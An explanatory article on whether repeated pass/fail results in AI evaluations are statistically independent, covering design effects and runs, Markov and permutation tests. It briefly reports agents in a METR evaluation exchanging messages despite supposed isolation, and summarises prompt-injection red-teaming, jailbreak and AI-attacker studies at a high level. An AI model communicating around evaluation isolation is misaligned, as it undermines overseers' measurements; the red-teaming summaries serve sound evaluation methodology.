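# Testing whether repeated pass/fail results in AI evaluations are independent

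## What independence means for a sequence of passes and failures

Evaluators of AI systems often run the same test many times, record each result as a pass or a failure, and report the share of failures with an error bar. The usual formula for that error bar holds only if the results are independent, which means roughly that knowing one result doesn't help predict any other. A hundred dependent results can contain less information about the failure rate than twenty independent ones, in which case the usual error bar is far too narrow.

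Red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weak points, produces sequences of passes and failures. In September 2026 Anthropic published one such set of results in the system card (a developer's safety report) for its model Claude Fable 5.1. The attacks were prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in a web page, hoping that a model browsing the page will obey them. Anthropic made ten attempts at each of 110 scenarios, with its additional safeguards switched off. Of the 1,100 attempts, 29 (2.64%) succeeded.

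A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and repeating its tasks produces the same sort of record. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) gave AI coding agents a single task 52 times for each pairing of agent and model. Its grades lie on a continuous scale, but any pass mark would turn each pairing's grades into 52 pass/fail results. Most evaluators repeat tasks far fewer times. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) argues that papers too often base their pass rate on one attempt per task or fail to state how many attempts they made.

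### Tosses, coins and bags of coins

A *trial* is one complete run of an evaluation, ending in a pass or a failure. A *failure*, coded 1, means that the tested model did what the evaluation counts against it, such as giving in to an attack in red-teaming. If the evaluation were a coin-tossing experiment, each toss would be a trial and tails would be a failure. A *campaign* is a set of trials run together under one setup, such as a hundred tosses of one coin in one afternoon.

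The standard assumption about such a sequence is that its trials are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Either condition can hold without the other. Trials are *identically distributed* if they all have the same probability of failure. Alternating between a fair coin and a biased one violates this condition, although no toss influences the next. Trials are *independent* if no outcome changes the probability of another. Tossing a fair coin once and recording the result a hundred times violates only this condition, because every entry has an even chance of being tails but the first entry determines the rest.

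*Exchangeability* is a weaker condition, which requires only that every reordering of the sequence is equally probable. Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one landing tails 20% of the time and the other 80%. Somebody draws a coin without learning its kind and tosses it repeatedly. The sequence is exchangeable because three tails and seven heads, for example, are as probable in one order as in any other. But the tosses are not independent, because getting tails on the first toss raises the probability of tails on the second from 50% to 68%, since it is evidence that the coin is the kind that lands tails 80% of the time.

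By a theorem of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, any exchangeable sequence of passes and failures that could continue without end behaves like repeated tosses of one coin drawn from some such bag. The outcomes are i.i.d. once the hidden failure rate is known. *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (Lin, Frei and de la Peña, 2026) derives the uncertainty of benchmark scores from this theorem and restates one of its consequences, that the covariance between any two outcomes equals the variance of the hidden rate. In the bag, the rate is 0.2 or 0.8, and its variance is 0.09. Dividing by the variance of a single toss (0.25) gives a correlation of 0.36 between any two tosses, however far apart.

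### Serial and common-cause dependence

Trials in a campaign can be dependent in two ways. In *serial dependence*, an outcome's probability depends on earlier outcomes in the sequence. For example, someone who starts each coin toss with the last result facing up, and barely flips the coin, tends to repeat that result. In *common-cause dependence*, the trials share an unrecorded condition that raises or lowers all their failure probabilities together. This happens when one coin is drawn from a bag of coins with different biases and used for every toss.

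Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, finds that in language-model services, earlier responses affect later prompts and separate requests can share incidents, caches or serving routes. Zhao concludes that assuming independence needs its own justification, and that running more tests does not provide one.

Anthropic's browser test contains a condition of the second sort, though Anthropic did record it. In 16% of the attempts, a safety classifier was triggered and the session switched to an older model. Those attempts account for 21 of the 29 failures, a failure rate of about 12%, against less than 1% for the others. If a scenario's content affects whether the classifier is triggered, the ten attempts at that scenario tend to switch together, and a reader who saw only passes and failures would be looking at a mix of results from two different failure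 rates.

Serial dependence affects the order of the outcomes, so tests of that order can detect it. Such tests cannot detect a common cause that stays constant through a campaign, because it leaves the sequence exchangeable.

### Independent given what?

If a coin is drawn from a bag of coins with different biases and tossed repeatedly, the tosses are independent for someone who knows which coin was drawn but correlated for everyone else. The tosses are physically the same in both cases, so calling trials independent only makes sense if one says what is held fixed.

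In evaluations the thing to hold fixed is usually the task. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the variation that comes from a model answering the same question differently each time (prediction noise) from the variation that comes from having drawn these questions and not others (data noise). The two add up to the total. For passes and failures with overall rate p and task rates pᵢ, the identity is

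p(1 − p) = variance of the pᵢ + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

Trials can be independent given the task, and the last term then describes them completely. They can still be correlated when an evaluator pools the tasks, because two trials of the same task share its difficulty.

Published results show how strong this effect is. If all 1,100 of Anthropic's attempts had been i.i.d. with a 2.64% success rate, about 26 of the 110 scenarios should have had at least one successful attack, but only 10 did. *cua-speedrun* (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempt 50 computer-use tasks five times each. The model earned full credit in all five trials on 40 tasks and in none of the trials on five tasks, whereas i.i.d. trials with the same overall rate would give about 25 and zero. The split is less extreme when the tasks suit the model's level. *AgentLens* (2026), which deliberately chose a mid-range model for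 its repeats, found mixed results over five trials on 16 of 32 test points. None of these counts is evidence that one attempt influenced another, because differences in task difficulty are enough to produce them. For a related reason, Lin and colleagues call the independence assumption implausible for benchmarks that combine many subjects.

*DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, separates variation between trials from variation between tasks. It computes an error "under independent trials" from the spread of five trials within each task, and an interval by resampling the tasks.

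### The design effect

If the trials are i.i.d. with failure probability p, the observed share of failures in n trials, p̂, has variance p(1 − p)/n. To get a 95% interval, the evaluator substitutes p̂ for p in this formula, takes the square root to get the standard error, and goes 1.96 standard errors to either side of p̂ (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025, *Don't use the CLT in LLM evals*). With 10 failures in 100 trials, the standard error is 3 percentage points and the margin is about 6.

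Dependence multiplies the variance by a factor that the survey statistician Leslie Kish named the *design effect* in 1965. The variance of a sum contains one term for each trial and one for each pair of trials, and under independence the pair terms vanish. Under dependence they stay. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) derives the result by grouping the pairs according to their distance in the sequence. Among n trials there are n − k pairs that lie k places apart. If the correlation between outcomes depends only on that distance, call it ρₖ, the *lag-k autocorrelation*. The sum then becomes the expression that *Quasi-Reliable Estimates of Effective Sample Size* (2017) gives for the exact variance of a mean:

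design effect = 1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n) ρₖ, summed over k from 1 to n − 1.

If all pairs have the same correlation ρ, as with the coin from the bag, the weights add up to (n − 1)/2 and the expression shrinks to

design effect = 1 + (n − 1)ρ.

Dividing n by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent trials that would estimate the failure rate equally well.

If every pair of outcomes in the earlier example of 100 trials with 10 failures has a correlation of only 0.05, one failure raises the probability of another from 10% to 14.5%. Equivalently, the hidden failure rate varies from campaign to campaign with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the 100 trials give about as much information as 17 independent trials, and the 95% margin of error grows from 6 percentage points to about 14.

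An interval of 10% plus or minus 14 points includes negative failure rates, which are impossible, so the simple interval is unsuitable here too. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that it is unreliable for small samples, and they recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which always stays between 0 and 100%. The Wilson interval runs from about 6% to 17% with 100 independent trials, and from about 3% to 32% with 17 effective trials.

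The number of trials matters as much as the correlation. The same formula applies in medical trials that treat patients in groups. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* shows that a correlation of only 0.01 increases the standard error by about 4% with 10 observations per group, by 41% with 100, and more than threefold with 1,000. Under equal correlation, the effective sample size can never exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.05 that limit is 20, so extending an evaluation from 100 trials to 1,000 raises the effective sample size only from 17 to just under 20.

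Serial dependence reduces the effective number of trials much less when it fades with distance. If neighbouring outcomes have a correlation of 0.05, outcomes two places apart have a correlation of 0.05 squared, and so on, the design effect for 100 trials is only 1.10, which leaves about 91 effective trials. The correlation between neighbours alone is therefore a poor guide to how many effective trials are lost.

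The design effect also depends on what is held fixed, and it can fall below 1. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, Nguyen (2026) had a small coding agent attempt 128 tasks eight times each, in two rounds of four. The agent never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved 10, so all the variation between repeats comes from the other 35. Treating the trials of one round as a single i.i.d. pool gives a standard error of 1.75 points for the solve rate. This is too large for a claim about these 128 tasks. With the tasks held fixed, the standard error is 1.01 points, because tasks that always fail or always succeed contribute no noise. The two rounds differed by 1.17 points. These standard errors imply a correlation of about 0.67 between two trials of the same task. For a claim about new tasks of the same kind, the i.i.d. figure is too small, since the design effect of four trials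 per task is 1 + 3 × 0.67, or about 3, which raises the standard error to about 3 points. Even that is probably too small, since Nguyen notes that tasks from the same software repository tend to succeed and fail together.

### What a test can establish

A test of independence starts from a *null hypothesis*, here that the trials are i.i.d., and uses a quantity that dependence should push to an extreme, such as the number of times the outcome changes from one trial to the next. The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of getting a value at least as extreme as the one observed. The tester rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value falls below a threshold chosen beforehand, usually 0.05. The *size* of a test is its false alarm rate, the probability that it rejects when independence holds. Its *power* is the probability that it rejects when independence fails. The tester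 can set the size, at least approximately, but the power depends on the form and strength of the dependence and on the number of trials.

If someone tosses a fair coin once and copies the result to make a record of four entries, the entries are always equal. Four independent tosses of a fair coin also come out equal one time in eight, so the p-value is 0.125 and the tester does not reject independence. A test on four entries therefore has no power even against total dependence. With six entries, the p-value drops to 0.03 and the tester rejects every time.

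This is why statisticians write that they "fail to reject" independence, not that they have shown it. Nguyen likewise writes that "no difference was detected" between agents, and notes that none of the experiments was large enough to show that two agents are equal. Failing to reject independence supports it only to the extent that the test had a good chance of detecting the dependence that would matter for the error bar.

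Evaluators can take three views on how to handle possible dependence between trials. One is that resetting the system between trials secures independence, because nothing then carries over from one to the next. A second is that evaluators can test the recorded results for dependence and use the i.i.d. formula if they find none. A third is that the estimate should allow for dependence regardless of the test result, since the trials may share a condition that no test of the sequence can reveal.

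## The view that resetting the system between trials secures independence

A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far and its weights, which are numbers set during training. Software then picks a token at random according to those probabilities. Answering a prompt does not change the weights, so if an evaluator opens a fresh session for every trial, sends the same prompt and draws new random numbers, nothing carries over from one trial to the next.

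The argument amounts to a short proof. Write the outcome of trial i as

Yᵢ = f(w, x, e, Uᵢ),

where w stands for the weights, x for the prompt, e for the rest of the setup (the tools, the serving computers, the judge that grades the answer) and Uᵢ for the random numbers in that trial. If w, x and e stay the same and the Uᵢ are independent draws from one distribution, the outcomes are i.i.d., because functions of independent quantities are themselves independent.

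The proof is attractive because it needs no data. If its premises hold, it works as well for two trials as for two thousand, unlike a statistical test. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, say that many studies of language models implicitly assume that repeated queries under fixed conditions are independent draws from one stable distribution.

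### The origin in software testing

Engineers used this argument long before language models, for safety systems that act only on demand, such as the protection system of a nuclear power plant. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives the typical justification for treating such a system's results as i.i.d., which is that demands are rare and the software and its surroundings are effectively "reset" between them. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) assumes at most one demand a year and gives a common range of one demand every 10 to 10,000 years. For software already in service, *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) lists similar assumptions: errors are rare and independent, the process that triggers them doesn't change over time, and the system restarts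 after each failure.

Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues (2017) developed a statistical testing method for digital safety systems of this kind and applied it to a control system at a test reactor in Idaho. Zhao describes the simplest version of such a test, in which the program is deterministic and the only randomness comes from the assessor's random selection of demands from those expected in use. The reset ensures that the program is always in the same state when it receives a given demand.

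An evaluator who repeats one prompt a hundred times makes no such draw, so the independence has to come entirely from the random numbers inside the model. The trials also lack the long gaps between demands. A server overload will be over before a demand that arrives a year later, but it can affect every trial sent within the hour.

Reliability researchers have also been wary of assuming independence in their own field. Salako and Zhao call any such model "necessarily a postulate". Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi complained in *Effects of Failure Correlation on Software in Operation* (2000) that much of the literature did not seriously address how easily successive software failures could violate independence.

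### What can carry over from one trial to the next

The most obvious thing to reset is the conversation. If several trials share a conversation, or if the service keeps a memory of the user between conversations, earlier answers become part of later prompts, which produces serial dependence.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, tested whether shared context affected scores in their own study. They sent 200 questions about social bias one after another in a single browser session, and also sent each as a fresh request. Claude Haiku scored 84.0% in the shared session and 83.1% with fresh requests, and ChatGPT Instant scored 93.9% and 93.7%. Neither difference was statistically significant. This is reassuring about average accuracy, but it doesn't rule out dependence, because shared context could make errors cluster without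 changing the average.

An agent's tools can carry state between trials even when the model does not. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) had four models each try 100 times to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, using the same prompt every time. One of their tools, sqlmap, looks for a database flaw called SQL injection and saves its findings to disk. Erdem did not clear these findings between trials, so 398 of the 400 trials started with findings from an earlier one. Erdem estimates that this shortened each trial by 5 to 30 seconds and did not change the number of steps. But Erdem counted an injection as successful when sqlmap reported a vulnerable parameter, so a saved finding could in principle have affected the outcome as well as the timing.

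A cached response is a more extreme case. Some services store the answer to a prompt and return it when the same prompt arrives again. The first outcome then determines all the later ones, so a hundred recorded results contain only one answer. Another common type of cache stores the model's intermediate calculations on the prompt. It does not create this dependence, because the software still samples a new answer each time.

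Resetting the system between trials does not prevent trials that overlap in time from influencing each other. In August 2026 the evaluation organisation METR reported that supposedly isolated agents in an evaluation had exchanged messages. If one agent can pass on what it has learned, the outcome of its trial can affect the others. This is a form of serial dependence, although the recorded order of simultaneous trials may not match the order of influence.

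In red-teaming, the attacker is also part of the system. A person or program that revises the next attempt after seeing one fail carries information forward, even if the evaluator fully resets the model under attack. This is also serial dependence, and the attempts aren't identically distributed either, because the chance of success changes as the attacker learns. Wiping the attacker's memory after every attempt would remove the dependence, but the evaluator would then be measuring the success rate of an attacker who doesn't learn. To measure the success rate of one who does, an evaluator can count a whole series of attempts as one trial and start each series with a fresh attacker.

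### What trials can share

Computers generate random numbers from a starting value, the *seed*, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. If every fresh session starts from the same seed, every trial uses the same random numbers and gives the same result unless something else varies. The seed is then a common cause of the results, and a more thorough reset makes the problem worse because it removes other sources of variation.

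Greedy decoding has the same effect, because the software always picks the most probable token and so uses no random numbers. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, held the whole setup fixed and found that greedy answers were byte-for-byte identical, so repeating such a trial adds no information.

In practice, greedy answers often vary. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested the usual explanation, batching. Servers process several requests together, and the batch size can change the order in which they add numbers and hence how they round them. A tiny rounding difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, after which the answers diverge. Xu and colleagues had the model Qwen3-8B answer 200 mathematics problems greedily, twice with 64 requests in progress at once and twice strictly one at a time. Between the two passes, the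 verdict (correct or incorrect) changed on 16 problems with 64 requests in progress and on 4 with one at a time (p = 0.005). They attribute the remaining changes to other customers' requests on the same servers or to lower-level variation that a customer cannot control.

When a server processes trials together, batching is a shared cause of their outcomes. The experiment shows that batching affects outcomes, but it does not show that trials in the same batch tend to fail together. With greedy decoding, batching even makes repeated answers less alike, because they would otherwise be identical.

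The date is easier to overlook. Many open models come with a template that inserts the current date into the system prompt, the hidden text that precedes the user's message. Zahran and colleagues tested six models on four benchmarks with greedy decoding, changing only the date, which they set to nine values between 2024 and 2026. From one date to another, a median of 6.6% of answers switched between correct and incorrect. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3%, about as many as changing the batch size from 32 to 8 (4.2%). None of the eleven widely used evaluation packages they examined fixes the date by default.

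All trials on one day share the date, so it is a common cause of their results, but how much it matters depends on what the evaluator repeats. Accuracy on a whole benchmark typically changed by only 2.3 percentage points between dates, because most of the switches between right and wrong answers cancelled out. Repeating a single attack allows no such cancellation. Zahran and colleagues took jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) that had worked on the small model Llama-3.2-3B and found that 15–32% of them failed under another plausible date. A hundred greedy repetitions of one of these attacks on a single day would all reflect that day's date.

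Even when a model's weights are fixed, its provider can change the filters, hidden instructions or routing of requests without telling customers, or run short of capacity. An unannounced update changes the failure probability of every later trial. In Erdem's study, a capacity shortage cut short 39 of Claude Sonnet 4's 100 trials. Of the model's 1,135 calls, 91 returned server-overload errors, and the testing software did not retry them.

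The errors came in clusters, and after one overloaded call, the next recorded step was another error 88% of the time. SQL injection succeeded in 84% of the first 50 trials and 54% of the last 50 (p = 0.002), while the other three models showed no such trend. For all 100 trials, Erdem gives a success rate of 69% with a 95% interval from 59.4% to 77.2%, which contains neither half's rate. The overload was a common cause, but it left a pattern in the order of the results because it came and went during the campaign.

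Trials also share the software that records their outcomes. Erdem's program labelled every overload error as a refusal by the model, so an earlier draft of the study reported that Claude refused in 42% of trials, although the full logs contained no refusals. When another language model grades the answers, its mistakes can also cluster. Wang and colleagues checked 1,280 graded answers by hand, most of them marked wrong, and found 17 grading errors, ten of them on TruthfulQA, a benchmark that supplied only a fifth of the answers. Random grading errors that are independent between trials bias the failure rate but don't make the trials dependent. A judge that consistently misreads one kind of answer is a common cause, because it raises or lowers the chance of a recorded failure in every trial likely to produce such answers. If the judge sees its earlier verdicts while grading, the dependence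 is serial.

### Whether the time of day matters

If server load affects the quality of answers and not just their availability, performance should follow daily and weekly patterns of use. Tschisgale and Wulff looked for such patterns in one fixed version of GPT-4o. Every three hours from August to October 2025, they sent it the same multiple-choice physics problem ten times, and they scored each of the 6,930 answers from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.63 and did not drift over the three months. They then averaged each group of ten and split the resulting series into cycles of different lengths. Six cycles, with periods from about 9 hours to a week, stood out and together accounted for 20.3% of the variance in the averages. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that providers may switch to methods that need less computation when demand is high, but they did not test this.

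The 20.3% is for averages of ten answers, in which most of the random variation has cancelled out. For single answers, the same rhythm would account for only about 2% of the variance. That is still enough to matter in a large campaign. If this 2% meant a correlation of 0.02 between any two trials run at the same time of the week, 100 trials in one sitting would have a design effect of about 3.

The published figures, however, suggest that the rhythm may be largely chance. Tschisgale and Wulff tested almost 90 cycle lengths separately at a 5% threshold, so about four would pass through noise alone. The variance is stronger evidence. The six cycles have a combined power of 0.00139, and if this is 20.3% of the total, the averages had a variance of about 0.0069. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.26, so averages of ten independent answers should have a variance of 0.26²/10, or about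 0.0068. The averages therefore varied hardly more than they would have if time made no difference. A real rhythm that supplied a fifth of the variance would have raised it to about 0.0085.

Wang and colleagues found almost no effect of time in a larger and more varied dataset. They had timestamps for 50,173 calls to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on nine benchmarks, between March and May 2026. For each system, they fitted a regression that controlled for the question and for whether the call went through the chat interface or the API. Adding the hour of the day explained at most another 0.11% of the variance in correctness, and adding the day of the week at most 0.04%. Some of this is probably chance, since allowing a separate level for each of 24 hours always improves the fit a little. They also compared three accounts per provider and found no significant differences,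 although ChatGPT's accuracy ranged from 90.7% to 93.9% across accounts (p = 0.08).

These results make it unlikely that regular variation by time of day causes serious dependence. They provide much less evidence about irregular events, because a single night of overload like the one in Erdem's study would barely change an average over all nights but can ruin a campaign run that night.

### A reset also restores the shared conditions

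Resetting the system makes trials independent only *given* the weights, the prompt and the rest of the setup, which a reset does not vary. In the bag-of-coins example, resetting is like picking up the same coin before each toss. If the date, the seed or the judge is unusual, a perfect reset restores that same unusual condition before every trial.

If an evaluator resets the system completely and uses new random numbers for each trial, the i.i.d. formula gives the right error bar for the failure rate of one model version with one prompt on one date. But users will meet the system over the coming months, and the error bar for their failure rate must also include variation from day to day. A campaign run on one day can't measure that variation because it samples only that day's conditions.

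This explains why researchers concerned about the same hidden conditions recommend opposite remedies. Zahran and colleagues advise evaluators to fix the date, log it and report it. Tschisgale and Wulff advise them to spread their measurements evenly over at least a week. Fixing a condition removes the dependence it causes but limits the result to that condition. Spreading the trials out lets the result cover more conditions, but trials on the same day may still resemble each other, so the evaluator can no longer treat every trial as independent. A hundred trials spread over 20 days sample only 20 dates, and if the date strongly affects the outcome, the error bar should be closer to that of 20 independent trials than to that of 100.

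## Tests that use the order of the outcomes

The argument from resetting depends on premises that can be false without the evaluator knowing, for example because of a capacity shortage like the one in Erdem's study. On the second view, evaluators should therefore use the recorded results to check independence. If the trials are i.i.d., failures should be scattered randomly through the sequence. If they cluster, or alternate with passes too regularly, the i.i.d. model is probably wrong, whatever the evaluator believes about the reset.

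All the tests below use one invented log of 40 trials, with 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure:

000000 111 00000 1111 0000000 11 0000 111 000000

The spaces in the log only mark where the outcome changes. The log has 28 passes and 12 failures in nine streaks, of lengths 6, 3, 5, 4, 7, 2, 4, 3 and 6. The failure rate is 30%, and the i.i.d. formula gives a standard error of 7.2 percentage points. Neither number depends on the order of the outcomes, so a tester can use the order to check the independence assumption behind the standard error.

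### Counting the streaks

People are bad at judging randomness by eye. *Runs tests*, by Ley and Paindaveine, describes a classroom experiment in which half the children toss a coin 200 times and the other half invent a sequence of 200 tosses. The teacher can usually tell which sequences are invented because the children who make them up avoid long streaks. A real sequence of 200 tosses has a more than 95% chance of containing a streak of five or more.

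The runs test counts streaks, which statisticians call runs, instead of judging them by eye. It goes back to *On a Test Whether Two Samples are from the Same Population* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1940), which used it to compare two samples of measurements. They sorted all the measurements by size, labeled each one 1 or 0 according to its sample, and counted the streaks of labels. If both samples come from the same population, the labels should be well mixed, so a small number of streaks is evidence of a difference. Other statisticians then applied the same count to outcomes in order of time.

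The number of streaks is one more than the number of times the outcome changes between neighbouring trials. If the trials are i.i.d., all orders of the 28 passes and 12 failures are equally probable, as if someone had shuffled a deck of 40 cards. Two neighbouring cards then differ with probability

2 × (28/40) × (12/39) = 0.431.

There are 39 neighbouring pairs, so the expected number of changes is 39 × 0.431 = 16.8, and the expected number of streaks is 17.8.

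The standard deviation takes more counting, because two neighbouring pairs can have a trial in common. The variance of the number of changes is its expected square minus the square of its expectation. The expected square is a sum over all ways of choosing two of the 39 places, in order and with repeats allowed:

- Choosing the same place twice contributes 16.80 in total.
- Two adjacent places share a trial, and both have a change only if the three trials read 010 or 101. This has a probability of 0.2154, and there are 76 such choices, which contribute 16.37.
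- Two places further apart both have a change with a probability of 0.18199, and there are 1,406 such choices, which contribute 255.88.

The sum is 289.05. Subtracting 16.8² = 282.24 leaves a variance of 6.81 and a standard deviation of 2.61. For a passes and b failures in n trials, the expected number of streaks is 1 + 2ab/n and the variance is 2ab(2ab − n)/(n²(n − 1)). Ishibashi and Hino use these formulas to decide when a learning program has enough training examples (*Stopping criterion for active learning based on deterministic generalization bounds*, 2020).

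The log has 9 streaks, so z = (9 − 17.8)/2.61 = −3.4. A normal curve gives a probability of about 0.0004 for a value that low. With so few trials, counting the possible orders directly is safer, as Penn State's *Test for Randomness* does for the weights of 16 paint cans. The 40 outcomes have about 5.59 billion possible orders, of which about 5.1 million have 9 streaks or fewer. The exact p-value is therefore 0.0009, more than twice the normal estimate but still far below 0.05.

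Too few streaks mean that equal outcomes clump together, which also happens when the failure rate drifts during the campaign. Too many streaks mean that outcomes alternate. A tester who wants to detect either pattern includes extreme values on both sides of the expected number. Here the result is the same as when including only low values, because 12 failures can produce at most 25 streaks, which is closer to the expected 17.8 than 9 is.

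The runs test works best at detecting dependence between neighbouring outcomes. Klotz (1973), in *Statistical Inference in Bernoulli Trials with Dependence*, describes such dependence with two numbers, the overall failure rate and the probability that a failure follows a failure. In the log, these are 30% and 67% (8 of 12). Klotz notes that in this model, the runs test is the "uniformly most powerful unbiased" test of independence. An unbiased test rejects independence at least as often when outcomes are dependent as when they are independent. Among unbiased tests of the same size, the runs test has the highest power, whatever the true values of the two numbers.

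### The transition table

Another way to look at neighbours is to sort the 39 neighbouring pairs by what came before and what came after.

| | Next trial passes | Next trial fails |
|---|---|---|
| After a pass | 23 | 4 |
| After a failure | 4 | 8 |

Failures follow 15% of passes and 67% of failures. If the previous outcome made no difference, each count should be near its row total times its column total, divided by 39. The expected counts are then 18.7 for two passes in a row, 3.7 for two failures in a row and 8.3 for each of the mixed pairs. Each observed count differs from its expected count by 4.3. Squaring each difference, dividing by the expected count and summing the results gives a chi-square statistic of 10.5. Under independence, this statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time and 10.5 about 0.1% of the time (p ≈ 0.001).

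The p-value is close to that of the runs test because, for a given number of failures and given outcomes of the first and last trials, the number of changes determines all four entries in the table. The table therefore contains almost the same evidence as the streak count, but it also shows how large the effect is. *A Point on Discrete versus Continuous State-Space Markov Chains* (Muia and Longla, 2024) cites tests based on such counts from as early as 1947, and applications of the underlying model to alloy crystals, telecommunications and language.

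Banks use a closely related test to check their risk models. A value-at-risk model forecasts a loss that the bank should exceed only rarely, for example on 1% of days. A day with a larger loss is called a violation. Under a good model, violations are also unpredictable, so a violation today should not make one tomorrow more likely. The standard check comes from Christoffersen's *Evaluating Interval Forecasts* (1998). *Backtesting Value‐at‐Risk* explains that it tests independence against a first-order Markov chain, in which the probability of a violation depends only on whether there was one the day before.

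Christoffersen's test compares how well two models fit the same sequence. One model has a single failure probability, and the other has separate failure probabilities after a pass and after a failure. The tester fits each model by choosing the probabilities that make the observed sequence most likely. For the log, the single-rate model's failure probability is 12/39, and the two-rate model's are 4/27 after a pass and 8/12 after a failure. The two-rate model can never fit worse than the single-rate model, and here it makes the sequence about 165 times as likely. Twice the natural logarithm of that ratio is 10.2. *Real-time VaR Calculations for Crypto Derivatives in kdb+/q* (2023) gives the thresholds for this statistic as 3.841 at the 5% level and 6.635 at the 1% level, so the tester again rejects independence, with p close to 0.001.

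A rejection of independence does not identify the cause. *Continuous Hidden Markov Models for Equity Returns* (2026) applied the test to forecasts for SPY, a fund that tracks the US stock market. The test rejected independence for several quite different forecasting models, and the paper attributed the clustering to the market itself, where turbulent days tend to come together. Violations can cluster because they fall in the same turbulent period, even if one does not cause the next. The server overload in Erdem's study had the same kind of effect.

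The test also needs some failures. The study of crypto derivatives has no result for groups without a violation, and an evaluator whose system passes every trial would not get one either.

### Looking further back

Suppose an evaluator sends trials to four servers in turn, and one server is faulty. Each outcome then resembles the one four places earlier more than it resembles its neighbours. The classical runs test in effect measures only the correlation between neighbours, so it may miss dependence at longer distances, as Ley and Paindaveine point out. They mention a generalised version by Dufour, Hallin and Mizera that also uses longer distances.

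The most common test of this kind in time-series work is one that Greta Ljung and George Box proposed in 1978. The tester first estimates the autocorrelation at each distance up to some maximum m, and then computes

Q = n(n + 2) Σ ρ̂ₖ²/(n − k), summed over k from 1 to m,

where ρ̂ₖ is the estimated lag-k autocorrelation. Squaring makes positive and negative correlations count equally. In a long independent sequence, Q follows a chi-square distribution with m degrees of freedom, so the threshold at the 5% level is 3.84 for one lag and 11.07 for five.

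For the log, the first five autocorrelations are 0.51, 0.03, −0.34, −0.47 and −0.36, and Q is 33.4. The formula gives a p-value of a few millionths, but it is unreliable that far into the tail with only 40 pass/fail outcomes. Adjacent trials contribute 11.3 to Q, and trials four places apart contribute 10.4. The streaks of failures are two to four trials long and the streaks of passes between them are four to seven, so the system is usually passing again a few trials after a failure.

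Klotz's model does not predict this pattern. With a failure rate of 30% and a 67% chance that a failure follows a failure, its autocorrelations shrink from 0.52 to 0.27, 0.14 and 0.08 and never turn negative. The log looks more like the result of a disturbance that recurs at fairly regular intervals, although four bursts of failures are too few to establish that. Neither the streak count nor the transition table could have revealed this possible regularity.

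The Ljung–Box test can find dependence between results up to m positions apart, but the tester has to choose m before looking at the results. A small m can miss a pattern that repeats over a longer distance, while a large m raises the threshold for rejecting independence and adds noise from distances with no dependence, which makes dependence between neighbouring results harder to detect.

Regression is more flexible. *Spectral backtests of forecast distributions with application to risk management* (2017) describes a test by Engle and Manganelli that predicts each violation from earlier violations and the bank's own risk forecasts. An evaluator could likewise predict each outcome from several earlier ones and other logged data, such as the server, the time or the number of error messages. In Erdem's trials, the number of overload errors would have been an obvious predictor. Such a regression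 can also help separate serial dependence from a common cause, if the logs contain the cause.

### Shuffling the log

The chi-square thresholds come from large-sample theory, and 40 trials are not a large sample. A permutation test doesn't rely on that theory. The tester chooses a statistic, computes it for the log, then shuffles the 40 outcomes thousands of times and recomputes it after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of these orders, including the original, whose statistic is at least as extreme as the original's. If the trials are exchangeable, every order of the outcomes is equally probable, so the p-value has at most a 5% chance of being 0.05 or lower. This holds for any number of trials, failure rate or statistic.

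If the statistic is the number of streaks, the p-value is about 0.0009, because about nine in every 10,000 shuffles of the log have nine streaks or fewer. This matches the p-value from the exact runs test, which is itself a permutation test that goes through all the orders instead of sampling them. Ritzwoller and Romano (2019) prove in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy* that any test whose false alarm rate is exactly right for every possible failure rate must be a permutation test.

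The "hot hand" is the belief that basketball players who have just scored are more likely to score again. In 1985 Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky compared players' success rates after streaks of hits and after streaks of misses, found no convincing difference and called the belief a fallacy. Decades later Miller and Sanjurjo discovered that this comparison is biased in short sequences. For example, in three tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads among the tosses that follow a head averages 5/12, not 1/2, across the possible sequences where at least one toss follows a head. In simulations of 100 fair tosses, Ritzwoller and Romano found that the share of heads was on average 8 percentage points lower after three heads in a row than after three tails in a row. A tester who expects a difference of zero will therefore miss some real streakiness. A shuffling test needs no correction, because the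 shuffled sequences have the same bias.

The test is valid with any statistic, but the choice of statistic determines which kinds of dependence it can detect. In the log, the failure rate is 52 percentage points higher after one failure than after one pass, and 32 points higher after two consecutive failures than after two consecutive passes. With streaks of three, the difference is less than 2 points, so a test using only that comparison would have missed the dependence. Ritzwoller and Romano show that each comparison works best if the failure probability shifts only after streaks of the length it uses. In large samples, the comparison after single outcomes detects dependence between consecutive outcomes as well as the best unbiased test does.

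The length of the longest streak of failures is even less sensitive here. The longest streak in the log is four, and about 15% of all orders contain a streak of failures at least that long, so p is 0.15 and the tester does not reject independence. This statistic suits a system that fails for one long stretch, but the log has four short stretches.

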